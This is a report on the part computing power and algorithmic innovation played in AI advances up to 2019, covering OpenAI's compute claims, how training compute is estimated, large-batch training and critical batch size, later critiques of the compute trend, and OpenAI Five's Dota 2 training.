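# The role of computing power and algorithmic innovation in the AI advances of 2019

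## OpenAI's 2019 claim and the terms needed to understand it

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco artificial intelligence laboratory founded as a nonprofit in 2015, announced that it was creating a company to raise money from investors, mainly because it needed more computing power. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had learned from experience that "the most dramatic AI systems use the most computational power" and do so "in addition to algorithmic innovations". It had therefore decided to grow much faster than it first planned. That would take billions of dollars over the following years for cloud computing, hiring and keeping talented people, and building AI supercomputers, in which fast links join many chips so that they can train one model together. The new company, OpenAI LP, would limit what investors could earn and pass anything above the limit to the nonprofit.

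The original sentence links to three pieces of evidence, and Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI LP* preserves the links. One is a 2018 OpenAI post about OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2. Another is the February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, a program that writes text. The third is OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimates how much arithmetic went into training well-known AI systems. The claim therefore generalises from two of the laboratory's own systems and one set of estimates. A blunter version had appeared in 2018, in the abstract of an O'Reilly conference talk by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, which attributed the laboratory's results to "simple ideas coupled with large amounts of computation".

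### Neural networks and the chips that train them

OpenAI Five and GPT-2 are both artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by sending numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products and passes the results on. The multipliers make up most of the network's parameters, whose values come from training rather than from a programmer. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with more examples, often for millions of steps. OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, without human games to copy.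 Training pushed its parameters towards actions that earned more reward, a method known as reinforcement learning.

In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman told members of the US Congress in 2018 that neural networks in their present form date from the 1980s, when computers could run only tiny ones that solved nothing interesting. By 2012 computers were fast enough for a team that included Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, to train AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters that sorted images far better than any rival method. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, reports that the network had to choose among 1,000 labels, and that for 18.9 per cent of test images the right one was not among its five best guesses.

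Running a trained model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, and each input goes only forward through the layers. Training on the same input takes about three times as much arithmetic, because of the backward pass, and a training run usually goes through its data many times. But users may run a model any number of times after a laboratory has trained it once. OpenAI judged in 2018 that most of the world's neural-network computing was for inference.

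OpenAI's 2019 claim concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. OpenAI chose this measure over the speed of a single chip or the size of the largest data centre because it thought training compute was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The figure normally covers only the final training run, not the experiments and failed attempts before it, so it understates how much compute a laboratory needs.

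Nearly all of this arithmetic consists of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor is good at doing varied tasks one after another. An accelerator is a chip suited to doing thousands of identical calculations at once. Examples include the graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed to draw computer graphics, and the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designed for neural networks.

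Chips also improve with time. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, and people often use the term loosely for the growth of computing power in general. *AI and compute* gives the interval as two years, while Brockman's testimony to Congress gives it as 18 months. Doubling every two years produces an eightfold increase over six years, and doubling every 18 months produces a sixteenfold one. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing far faster than either. OpenAI attributed part of that growth to better chips, but more of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. A laboratory that wanted to stay on the trend therefore could not simply wait for better hardware. It also had to pay for more chips, which connects the claim about computing power to a request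 for billions of dollars.

### Measuring training compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. (The similar-looking FLOPS, or FLOP/s, is a speed, the number of operations per second.) Since training runs involve absurdly large numbers of FLOP, OpenAI counted in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second kept up for a day:

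10^15 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^19 operations

OpenAI rounds this to 10^20 and compares the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time. A machine that sustains ten petaflop/s completes one petaflop/s-day of computation in 2.4 hours.

In this count, a multiplication followed by an addition is two operations, as it is in Our World in Data's records of training compute. A low-precision operation counts the same as a high-precision one, although it takes fewer computing resources. The count is meant to cover the operations the chips performed, which are always fewer than the maximum their makers advertise.

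OpenAI had two ways of making such an estimate, and it worked AlexNet out by both. One starts from chip time. AlexNet took between five and six days to train on two GPUs, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second, or 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so OpenAI assumed that they ran at 33 per cent of their top speed:

2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

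OpenAI rounded the total to 5 × 10^17 operations before converting it, and so arrived at 0.0058.

The other way is to ignore the hardware and count the operations that the design of the network requires. One forward pass of AlexNet over one image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps. Each step is two operations, the backward pass brings the cost to three times that of the forward pass, and the training run went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

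1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

That comes to 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's own figure is 0.0054, presumably because it worked from less rounded inputs.

The two estimates agree more closely than one would expect from such a rough method. The chip-time estimate depends on the 33 per cent figure, which is a guess from experience. If the chips had run at half their top speed, the result would have been 0.0087 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, but it also used both methods on four other systems, including a translation network and a speech recogniser, and the two results never differed by more than a factor of about 1.4. That is accurate enough for comparisons across many orders of magnitude. According to OpenAI, OpenAI Five had used 800 petaflop/s-days by April 2019, roughly 140,000 times AlexNet's total, and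 no plausible error in either number could account for a difference that large.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, companies may use the same two methods to estimate training compute, working from either hardware use or the model's architecture, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, about 116,000 petaflop/s-days, is presumed to pose systemic risk.

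### What counts as an algorithmic innovation

The other half of the claim concerns algorithmic innovation. OpenAI acknowledged in *AI and compute* that this is difficult to track, whereas compute is "unusually quantifiable". In this report, the term means a new network design, a new training method, or a new way of using data or hardware that improves results or makes more compute usable. These kinds of innovation relate to compute in quite different ways.

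Some innovations make it possible to reach the same result with less compute. AlexNet's designers, for example, used what they called non-saturating neurons, units whose output keeps rising with their input instead of levelling off, because networks of such units learn in fewer steps. An innovation like this is a substitute for hardware, since a laboratory that has it needs fewer chips.

Other innovations let a laboratory use more compute than it otherwise could. Extra chips help only if the work can be divided among them, and for several years that was the main constraint. According to OpenAI, large experiments between 2014 and 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, and spreading the data over more of them brought diminishing returns. Researchers then found ways to use more chips. With very large batches, the network processes many examples before each adjustment of its parameters, so many chips can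 share the examples. In architecture search, a program trains many candidate networks to find a good design; OpenAI's estimate for one such project covers 12,800 networks. Expert iteration alternates between a slow search for good moves and training a network to imitate what the search finds, and the improved network then makes the next search better.

Other innovations make something new possible, and they can take very little compute. The generative adversarial network, introduced in 2014, trains two networks against each other, one to produce fake images and the other to detect them. OpenAI estimated that the original used less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days, about the same as AlexNet. The variational autoencoder, another method of generating data, used less than 0.0000055 petaflop/s-days.

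One idea can contribute in more than one of these ways. The transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that GPT-2 uses, translated better than earlier networks with less training compute, and it also divides well among many chips. Any clean split between "compute" and "algorithms" is therefore doubtful. When a new method lets ten times as many chips work on one model, the gain is recorded as extra compute, even though nobody could have used that compute without the method.

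### Four readings of the claim

OpenAI's sentence is loose enough for people to have taken it in several ways, and the evidence that would support one of them may be worthless for another. It could mean that:

- the most impressive systems happened to be the ones that used the most compute;
- those systems could not have existed without large amounts of compute;
- large amounts of compute are enough to produce such systems;
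- adding more compute will go on producing better systems.

The wording supports only the first. "Use the most" describes a pattern among existing systems, not its cause. Even that description is imprecise, because "dramatic" has no agreed measure. *AI and compute* cannot show whether impressive systems use more compute than unimpressive ones, since OpenAI picked the systems in it partly because they "used a lot of compute for their time".

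OpenAI's wording rules out the idea that compute alone is enough, because it lists algorithmic innovations alongside compute. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Greg Brockman* episode, in the spring of 2019, Brockman explicitly rejected the view that compute is all that matters, said that "you need both", and thought it unlikely that a larger GPT-2 would by itself learn to reason fully. But OpenAI's own example, OpenAI Five, gives more support to the view that compute is enough. It used an existing training method, Proximal Policy Optimization, on a huge scale, and OpenAI reported that it had learned long-term planning "without fundamental advances", which surprised the team. The post adds the condition that the program must also have a reasonable way of exploring the game. Compute was sufficient here only once somebody had found a method that could use it and had done a good deal of engineering.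 Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher, described this better than the official wording did in a reaction he wrote the day after the announcement. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) argued that OpenAI's behaviour made sense if its leaders believed that lots of compute and a few insights, "but not a lot", might soon produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which OpenAI means systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

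The sentence leaves open whether large compute was necessary, though the spending plan assumes it was. Not all important research needed it, as OpenAI had already acknowledged. *AI and compute* ends with a list of influential results that needed little compute, including the original transformer, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. In the podcast, Brockman made the narrower claim that some progress, and an increasing share of it, "does just require massive compute resources", while other ideas can come from people who have very little. That claim is defensible, but only relative to the methods of the day, because a system that needs a supercomputer under one algorithm may need much less compute under a later one.

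The investors' money depended most on the last reading, that gains would continue, but the announcement contains no argument for it. A year earlier, OpenAI had written more cautiously that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", at least within many current domains. Brockman told Congress in 2018 that nobody at OpenAI knew whether the coming growth in compute, together with near-term improvements in algorithms, would be enough for AGI. In the podcast he described plans to make GPT-2 ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger, and admitted that the laboratory did not know what it would get. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, he told reporters that OpenAI was "testing a hypothesis" that a neural network close in size to the human brain could learn to be an AGI, as reported in The Irish Times' *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*.

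## How training runs grew from 2012 to 2018

OpenAI's broadest evidence on computing power was *AI and compute*, published on 16 May 2018 by two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated the training compute of 15 systems and plotted it against time. The chart included systems that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail for an estimate. Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, training compute rose by a factor of more than 300,000. (AlphaGo Zero, from the London laboratory DeepMind, taught itself the board game Go.) On the best-fit line, training compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing a little more than tenfold each year.

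OpenAI calculated that doubling every two years, its version of Moore's law, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. When the post first appeared, its figures were slightly different. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), dated the following day, quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months and an 18-month Moore's law, under which the increase would have been twelvefold. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, which would take 36 years at one every two years but took a little over five.

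Errors as large as OpenAI allowed for, a factor of two or three in each estimate, would hardly weaken that conclusion. If its figure for AlexNet were three times too low and its figure for AlphaGo Zero three times too high, the true increase would be about 33,000-fold, and the doubling time between those two systems would be 4.1 months. If both errors were reversed, the doubling time would be 2.9 months.

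The choice of systems matters more, because there are only 15 and they do not fit the trend line closely. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, came after AlexNet but took about 200 times less compute. For Google's neural translation system, the hardware and training time available to OpenAI imply only about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI multiplied this by 32, because Google's production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much text but went through it once instead of ten times. That adjustment alone could make the result, 79 petaflop/s-days, three times too high or too low.

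OpenAI divided the growth into four periods. Before 2012, researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, few had the software to train on many GPUs at once, so most training runs used one to eight GPUs and took between 0.001 and 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 faster GPUs and took between 0.1 and 10 petaflop/s-days. In 2016 and 2017, new training methods, TPUs and faster links between chips made still larger runs possible, "at least for some applications". Multiplying AlexNet's total by 300,000 gives roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, more than twenty times the figure for Google's translation system.

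The chart leaves out six influential results that OpenAI listed separately because they needed little compute. The most demanding of them, the original transformer, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero. A 2014 paper on translation, which taught a network to align each word it produced with the relevant words of the original, took 0.018. Adam, a widely used rule for adjusting a network's parameters, took less than 0.0007, and word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers, took less than 0.00045. OpenAI made these estimates by only one method, so they are rougher than the others. The six results do not contradict a claim about the largest runs. But large runs were evidently using ideas from small experiments, since GPT-2 is a transformer.

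In November 2019 OpenAI extended the chart back to 1959, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network. In the older results, compute doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. OpenAI thought the pace both before and after 2012 was probably set by how much compute researchers could physically use and how much they were willing to spend. It also concluded that "AI winters", slumps in funding and enthusiasm for the field, had made little difference to the compute that learning systems used. This is a strong conclusion to draw from about ten results spread over half a century, especially as OpenAI aimed to estimate each one only to within a factor of ten. The extension also omits expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules, although they attracted much of the investment in those decades.

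### More chips, but not many more days

OpenAI's calculations show where the extra compute came from. These are four of the systems for which they give both the hardware and the training time:

| System | Chips | Top speed per chip (10^12 operations per second) | Days | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image labelling) | 2 | 1.58 | 5.5 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 8 | 3.5 | 10 | 0.093 |
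| Xception (image labelling) | 60 | 8.5 | 30 | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 800 | 4.2 | 28 | 31 |

Neural Architecture Search used more than 5,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. It used 400 times as many chips, but each was only 2.7 times as fast and ran for only five times as long. Training time had little room to grow. Across the nine systems for which OpenAI gives a duration, training time ranges from 4 to 30 days, while compute varies by a factor of more than 30,000.

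An architecture search can easily use more chips because its candidate networks train separately. Training a single network is harder to divide among chips. Each update to the network's parameters starts from the result of the previous one, so the updates have to happen in order, and the chips can share only the work within each update.

The usual way to split training across chips is data parallelism. Every chip holds a full copy of the network. At each step, the training program divides a batch of examples among the chips, and each chip calculates how the parameters should change to reduce the error on its share. The chips then exchange their results, average them and make the same adjustment to every copy. The average is an estimate of the gradient, which shows which way and how strongly to adjust each parameter. Data parallelism stops helping if the chips spend too long exchanging results,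 or if a larger batch doesn't make each step more useful.

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook dealt with both problems for one standard task in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017). They trained ResNet-50, a common image-labelling network, on ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train AlexNet. Training took 29 hours on 8 GPUs with batches of 256 images. Using 256 GPUs and batches of 8,192 images cut this to one hour, and the network was just as accurate.

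Earlier attempts at large batches had reduced accuracy. Alex Krizhevsky, after whom AlexNet is named, had found that the error rose by one per cent when the batch grew from 128 images to 1,024. A network that sees k times as many images per step takes k times fewer steps over the same data, so Goyal and colleagues made each step k times as large. This rule fails early in training, when the network is changing quickly, so they started with small steps and lengthened them gradually during the first five passes through the data. They also saved time by having the GPUs exchange results for one layer while still working on the next. Beyond about 8,000 images per batch, accuracy fell quickly. But by November, *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) had reported a run of only 15 minutes, using 1,024 GPUs and batches of about 32,000, with an accuracy of 74.9 per cent, compared with 76.3 for Goyal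 and colleagues.

The faster training runs used about as much compute as the original. Eight GPUs for 29 hours comes to 232 GPU-hours, while one hour on 256 GPUs and 15 minutes on 1,024 both come to 256. But laboratories could now put more compute into one network in the time their researchers were willing to wait. In the original 29 hours, 256 GPUs could do almost 30 times as much work. Most of this gain came from algorithmic innovation, in the form of changes to the training recipe.

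### The critical batch size

Facebook's researchers found their limit of 8,000 images by trial and error. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed a way to predict such limits.

A batch, like an opinion poll, estimates an average from a sample. If the examples pull the parameters in very different directions, a small batch gives mostly noise, and doubling it makes each step far more useful. Once the batch is big enough to estimate the average accurately, doubling it again doubles the computation per step but barely improves the result. The researchers call this turning point the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all the parameters and divided by the squared length of the true gradient. In their model, a step with a batch of this size makes half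 as much progress as a step with an unlimited batch.

Over a whole training run, this produces a trade-off between time and compute:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps a run takes to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples it processes in those steps. S_min is the fewest steps the run could need, however large the batches. E_min is the fewest examples it could need, however many steps it took. No run can achieve both minimums. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min.

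Suppose that a network needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 150 million examples. Its critical batch size is then 15,000, which happens to be the average that McCandlish and colleagues measured for ImageNet. The formula gives these results for three batch sizes:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 110,000 | 165 million |
| 15,000 | 20,000 | 300 million |
| 150,000 | 11,000 | 1,650 million |

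In the middle row, for instance, (20,000/10,000 − 1) × (300/150 − 1) = 1 × 1 = 1. If the laboratory adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so that every step takes the same time, training time is proportional to the number of steps and compute is proportional to the number of examples. Increasing the batch size from 1,500 to 15,000 then makes training 5.5 times faster and uses 1.8 times the compute, which is a good trade when speed matters. The next tenfold increase makes training only 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times the compute.

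To test the formula, the researchers trained networks on tasks from recognising handwritten digits to playing Dota 2. They tried many batch sizes, tuned the step size separately for each, and recorded how many steps and examples the network needed to reach various levels of performance. The formula fitted most of the results well. The critical batch size ranged from about 40 images for a network that learned to reproduce photographs of house numbers to 3 million game observations for a one-against-one version of Dota 2. Measuring it for the full game, with five players on each side, would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers gave as a lower bound the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team was already using, more than 8 million observations. The noise scale takes much less computing power to measure, but it is a less accurate estimate of the critical batch size. For one-against-one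 Dota it was 300,000, a tenth of the measured value.

Harder tasks seem able to use more chips in parallel. The noise scale for Dota was roughly a thousand times that for Atari games, but learning Dota took far fewer than a thousand times as many steps. McCandlish and colleagues therefore suggested that much of the additional compute for more powerful models could perhaps run in parallel. That would be good news for a laboratory that wanted to buy AI supercomputers, although the evidence at the highest noise scales came only from Dota.

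### How OpenAI changed its mind

OpenAI had not always thought that computing power mattered so much. On 19 February 2016, about two months after the laboratory's launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, its co-chair, that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He added that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell. He wrote that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of machines, though well worth having, "play a less important role". OpenAI (2024) released this email and two later ones in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, as part of its legal fight with Musk. OpenAI therefore chose what the public would see, but Sutskever wrote the emails years before the lawsuit.

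By 12 June 2017 he was telling Musk that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". He explained that a large cluster had previously let its owner run many experiments at once, but could not speed up any one of them. Running many experiments was not much of an advantage, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of GPUs with hundreds of CPUs to run an experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could manage in a similar time. As a result, the smallest cluster that would keep a laboratory competitive had grown 10 to 100 times. OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one to two months.

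The 95 per cent figure was Sutskever's judgement, and he gave no calculation for it. But the change he described was real. In a longer email on 12 July he gave two examples: Facebook had achieved a nearly proportional speed-up with 256 GPUs, and a Google project had used about 100 times the usual compute to find a good network design.

In the July email, Sutskever also argued that hardware matters because AI breakthroughs have consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train. He thought this had more to do with people than with AI. Researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads when experiments take longer, and they choose a bigger model when experiments are shorter. If the duration is more or less fixed, the available hardware determines which breakthroughs are possible. OpenAI's own calculations loosely support this pattern. The median of the nine training times is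 ten days, but only two of the nine fall between seven and ten.

In the same email, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas necessary for building AGI". Nobody knew how to get a system to use its understanding of one thing to learn another, how to make it curious, how to train it to find underlying causes as a scientist does, or how to prepare it for situations unlike those in its training. He compared computers to particle accelerators. Physics takes more than building accelerators, but no amount of cleverness can make up for one that is too small. Since 2016, he had come to expect the ideas to follow from the hardware. With enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days, he wrote, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found".

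This is the weakest step in the argument. He was thinking mainly of the history of neural networks, an old idea that began to work well once computers were fast enough. One such case does not show that missing ideas will turn up whenever the hardware is ready for them. Sutskever's other forecasts in the email are a further reason for caution. He wrongly expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and OpenAI to have completely solved adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, by the end of the following month.

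OpenAI's most direct experience of scaling came from Dota 2. Greg Brockman testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that Jakub Pachocki, a researcher, trained the first bot on 16 processor cores (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*). He said that the team had twice as many cores every week, "and the AI got 2x better". They kept expecting the improvement to taper off, but "it never did". Brockman had told much the same story on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2025, where he said that scale was "what we observed as the thing that was working for us", not something OpenAI had set out to prove.

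The numbers are plausible. Six doublings take 16 cores to 1,024, and Sutskever's June 2017 email mentions more than 1,000 cores for every Dota experiment. The gains might also have lasted, because in this kind of reinforcement learning many copies of the game run at once and supply the examples for each batch, so more cores mean larger batches. The one-against-one game had a critical batch size of 3 million observations, so it could use a great many cores before extra ones were wasted.

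Brockman gave no unit for "2x better", and playing strength has no natural one. He was also recalling events from nine years earlier, in a case in which he had a stake. Sutskever's emails support a more modest claim, that adding machines improved performance and every extra day of training made the bot stronger. Hardware was also not the only thing that changed from week to week. Szymon Sidor, who worked on the bot with Pachocki, said in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* that most of the work was engineering, which started from algorithms the team had already implemented. In July 2017 the bot could beat a strong test player but still lost to people who played "weirdly". On 11 August it beat the world's best players one against one, and it became one of the 15 points on OpenAI's chart.

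### Two challenges to the trend

Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, revised in February 2019, argued that OpenAI's chart was a reason to think very capable systems might arrive later than expected, though most readers had concluded the opposite. AI's progress since 2012 was already known, so anyone who had underestimated the growth of compute must have overestimated what compute achieves. On OpenAI's figures, that progress had taken about 18 doublings of compute, where a two-year Moore's law would have supplied fewer than three. Each doubling had therefore produced less than a sixth as much progress as someone who assumed Moore's law would have thought. Growth that fast was also harder to sustain, so Garfinkel expected progress to slow down fairly soon, at a disappointing level.

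Garfinkel considered this the default reading because people interpret similar figures this way in other fields. When spending on drug research rises exponentially and the number of new drugs does not, the industry worries. He saw one way to defend the optimistic view. There may be some threshold, such as the computing power of the human brain, beyond which it becomes easy to train systems that can do much of what people do, and faster growth would mean reaching it earlier. But a defender would have to estimate the threshold, show that growth would last long enough to reach it, and show that reaching it would be nearly sufficient for training such systems. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could do all three convincingly. He also pointed out that the chart covers only the best-funded projects, so it implies little about progress if progress depends on what a typical talented researcher can afford.

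His point about returns is sound and perhaps too mild, since better algorithms also contributed to the progress in those years. It is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the most dramatic systems use the most compute, but it implies that acting on that statement will be more expensive, because a laboratory that gains little from each doubling of compute will need many doublings.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) later revised the growth estimate using a larger dataset of 123 notable systems published since 1952. It found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, which roughly agrees with OpenAI's extension of its chart, and every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. Over five years, doubling every 5.7 months produces a 1,500-fold increase, compared with 200,000-fold at OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months.

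The two groups' results agree for the years they both covered. For the 31 systems between AlexNet and AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 6.2. Growth may have slowed after 2017, which would explain the longer figure, but they preferred the explanation that OpenAI had drawn one line through two kinds of systems. Most systems doubled their compute every five to six months, both before and after 2016. But from late 2015 a few large companies began to train exceptional systems, beginning with AlphaGo, on about 100 times as much compute as expected from the ordinary trend. A line that starts among ordinary systems and ends among exceptional ones is too steep. The exceptional group alone doubled only about every ten months.

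This division into groups is open to question. The researchers picked out the exceptional systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and the exceptional group has at most about twenty members. They said they were not confident in the distinction.

Growth in the very largest training runs slowed after 2017. According to a count by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between them. Sevilla and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including a chip shortage, the difficulty of building large enough clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept to themselves. The chart that OpenAI linked to in March 2019 was already a poor guide to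 how fast the largest published runs were growing.

Rapid growth returned. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to figures updated in November 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, slower than the trend OpenAI reported in 2018 but about four and a half times as fast as the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

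## Game-playing and robotics systems of 2019

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions at Dota 2, by two games to none. OpenAI Five was one of four prominent systems that year that learned by trial and error. The others were DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy video game StarCraft II; an OpenAI robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube; and DeepMind's MuZero, which learned board games and Atari games without being given the rules. All four needed large numbers of chips, but they relied on new methods to very different degrees.

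### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning works in a loop. At each step, the program receives an observation, such as the positions of the units it can see. A neural network, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible action, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The program sometimes receives a reward, such as one point for a win. In most such systems, a network also predicts how much reward is still to come. After a stretch of play, the training program compares these predictions with what followed. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that turned out better than predicted more likely in similar situations, and actions that turned out worse less likely. The adjusted policy then plays again.

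A win may come thousands of actions after the one that secured it. Training programs usually handle delay with a discount factor, γ, a number slightly below 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step of waiting. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the resulting time horizon as

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time per step. OpenAI Five took a step every 0.133 seconds, so a γ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. Rewards much further off than that have little influence on what the policy learns.

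In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, so it meets opponents of about its own strength. But it can forget how to beat its earlier versions and cycle through the same strategies, as a rock-paper-scissors player might switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. To guard against this, OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

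A collection of labelled photographs is finite, but a simulated game supplies new examples for as long as somebody pays for the processors, and thousands of copies can run at once. The examples become less useful as the system learns. Berner and colleagues found that learning slowed significantly when the data came from a policy about eight versions old, a delay of only a few minutes. Using each example two or three times could also halve the speed of learning. Such a system therefore needs a constant supply of new games, and most of the money is spent on playing them. For OpenAI Five, the GPUs that adjusted the parameters accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the cost, the GPUs that chose the actions for another 30 per cent, the ordinary processors that ran the game for 30 per cent, and overheads for the rest.

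However, learning does not speed up in proportion to the number of machines. In an experiment on early training, the Dota team used eight times as many machines to produce and process batches eight times as large. The program reached a given level of skill only about 2.5 times faster, so it used about 3.2 times as much compute. OpenAI's earlier work on the critical batch size had led the team to hope for a proportional gain. They had not tuned the step size separately for each batch size, and they suspected that large batches would help more later in training, when it became harder to improve at the game.

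### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, or hero, and sees only the parts of the map near the team's own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action about 20,000 times per game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess, and had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions at each step. Five copies of a network with 159 million parameters controlled the five heroes.

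The training method, Proximal Policy Optimization, dates from 2017. It limits how far one update can shift the probability of an action, so that an unrepresentative batch cannot ruin the policy. The team also added hand-chosen rewards for things that usually help to win, such as collecting resources, and these were important for success. Scale accounted for most of the rest, and Berner and colleagues called the scaling of existing methods the key ingredient. Between 480 and 1,536 GPUs adjusted the parameters, a similar number chose actions, and 80,000 to 172,800 processors ran the games. Compared with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, the network was 20 times as large, the batches 50 to 150 times as large and the training 25 times as long.

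"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" estimates that OpenAI Five had used 770 petaflop/s-days of training compute, give or take 50, by its April 2019 match against OG. This is slightly below the 800 that OpenAI announced that month. The estimate counts only the work of adjusting the parameters, which was less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's own chart implies more than twice as much compute for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, although the two counts may not cover the same work. OpenAI Five was therefore probably not the largest training run up to then.

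After the match, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days to find out whether inventive opponents could exploit it. The program won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. Opponents had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some of them before play began. Excluding those games, its win rate was 99.0 per cent. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

The contest used a restricted version of Dota 2. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) objected in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the DeepMind paper on AlphaStar, that OpenAI had simplified some rules, restricted the choice of heroes, written parts of the program by hand and let it see more than a camera view. OpenAI supported 17 of the 117 heroes, which allows about 4.9 million match-ups between two teams, compared with about 2 × 10^16 for the full set. The game also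 excluded items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items.

OpenAI replied that the program had become superhuman before the team replaced the scripts, and would probably play better without them. The program received the game's data directly because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation required, and the team did not believe that this distorted the comparison with people much. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person, but the team could not find reliable figures for professionals. These replies are reasonable but mostly untested. The match shows that an existing algorithm and enough compute could beat the best human team at a reduced version of the game, but not how much more compute the full version would have required.

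### Rerun, and what the first run paid for

After the match, OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch. It used the same algorithm as the first, but with the final game version, network design and list of inputs.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | About two months from 18 May 2019 |
| GPUs adjusting parameters | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
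| Processors running games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |
| Parameters | 43 million, later 159 million | 159 million |
| Petaflop/s-days | 770 by the match, 820 in all | 150 |

Rerun was trained with about a fifth of the compute used for OpenAI Five. It won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

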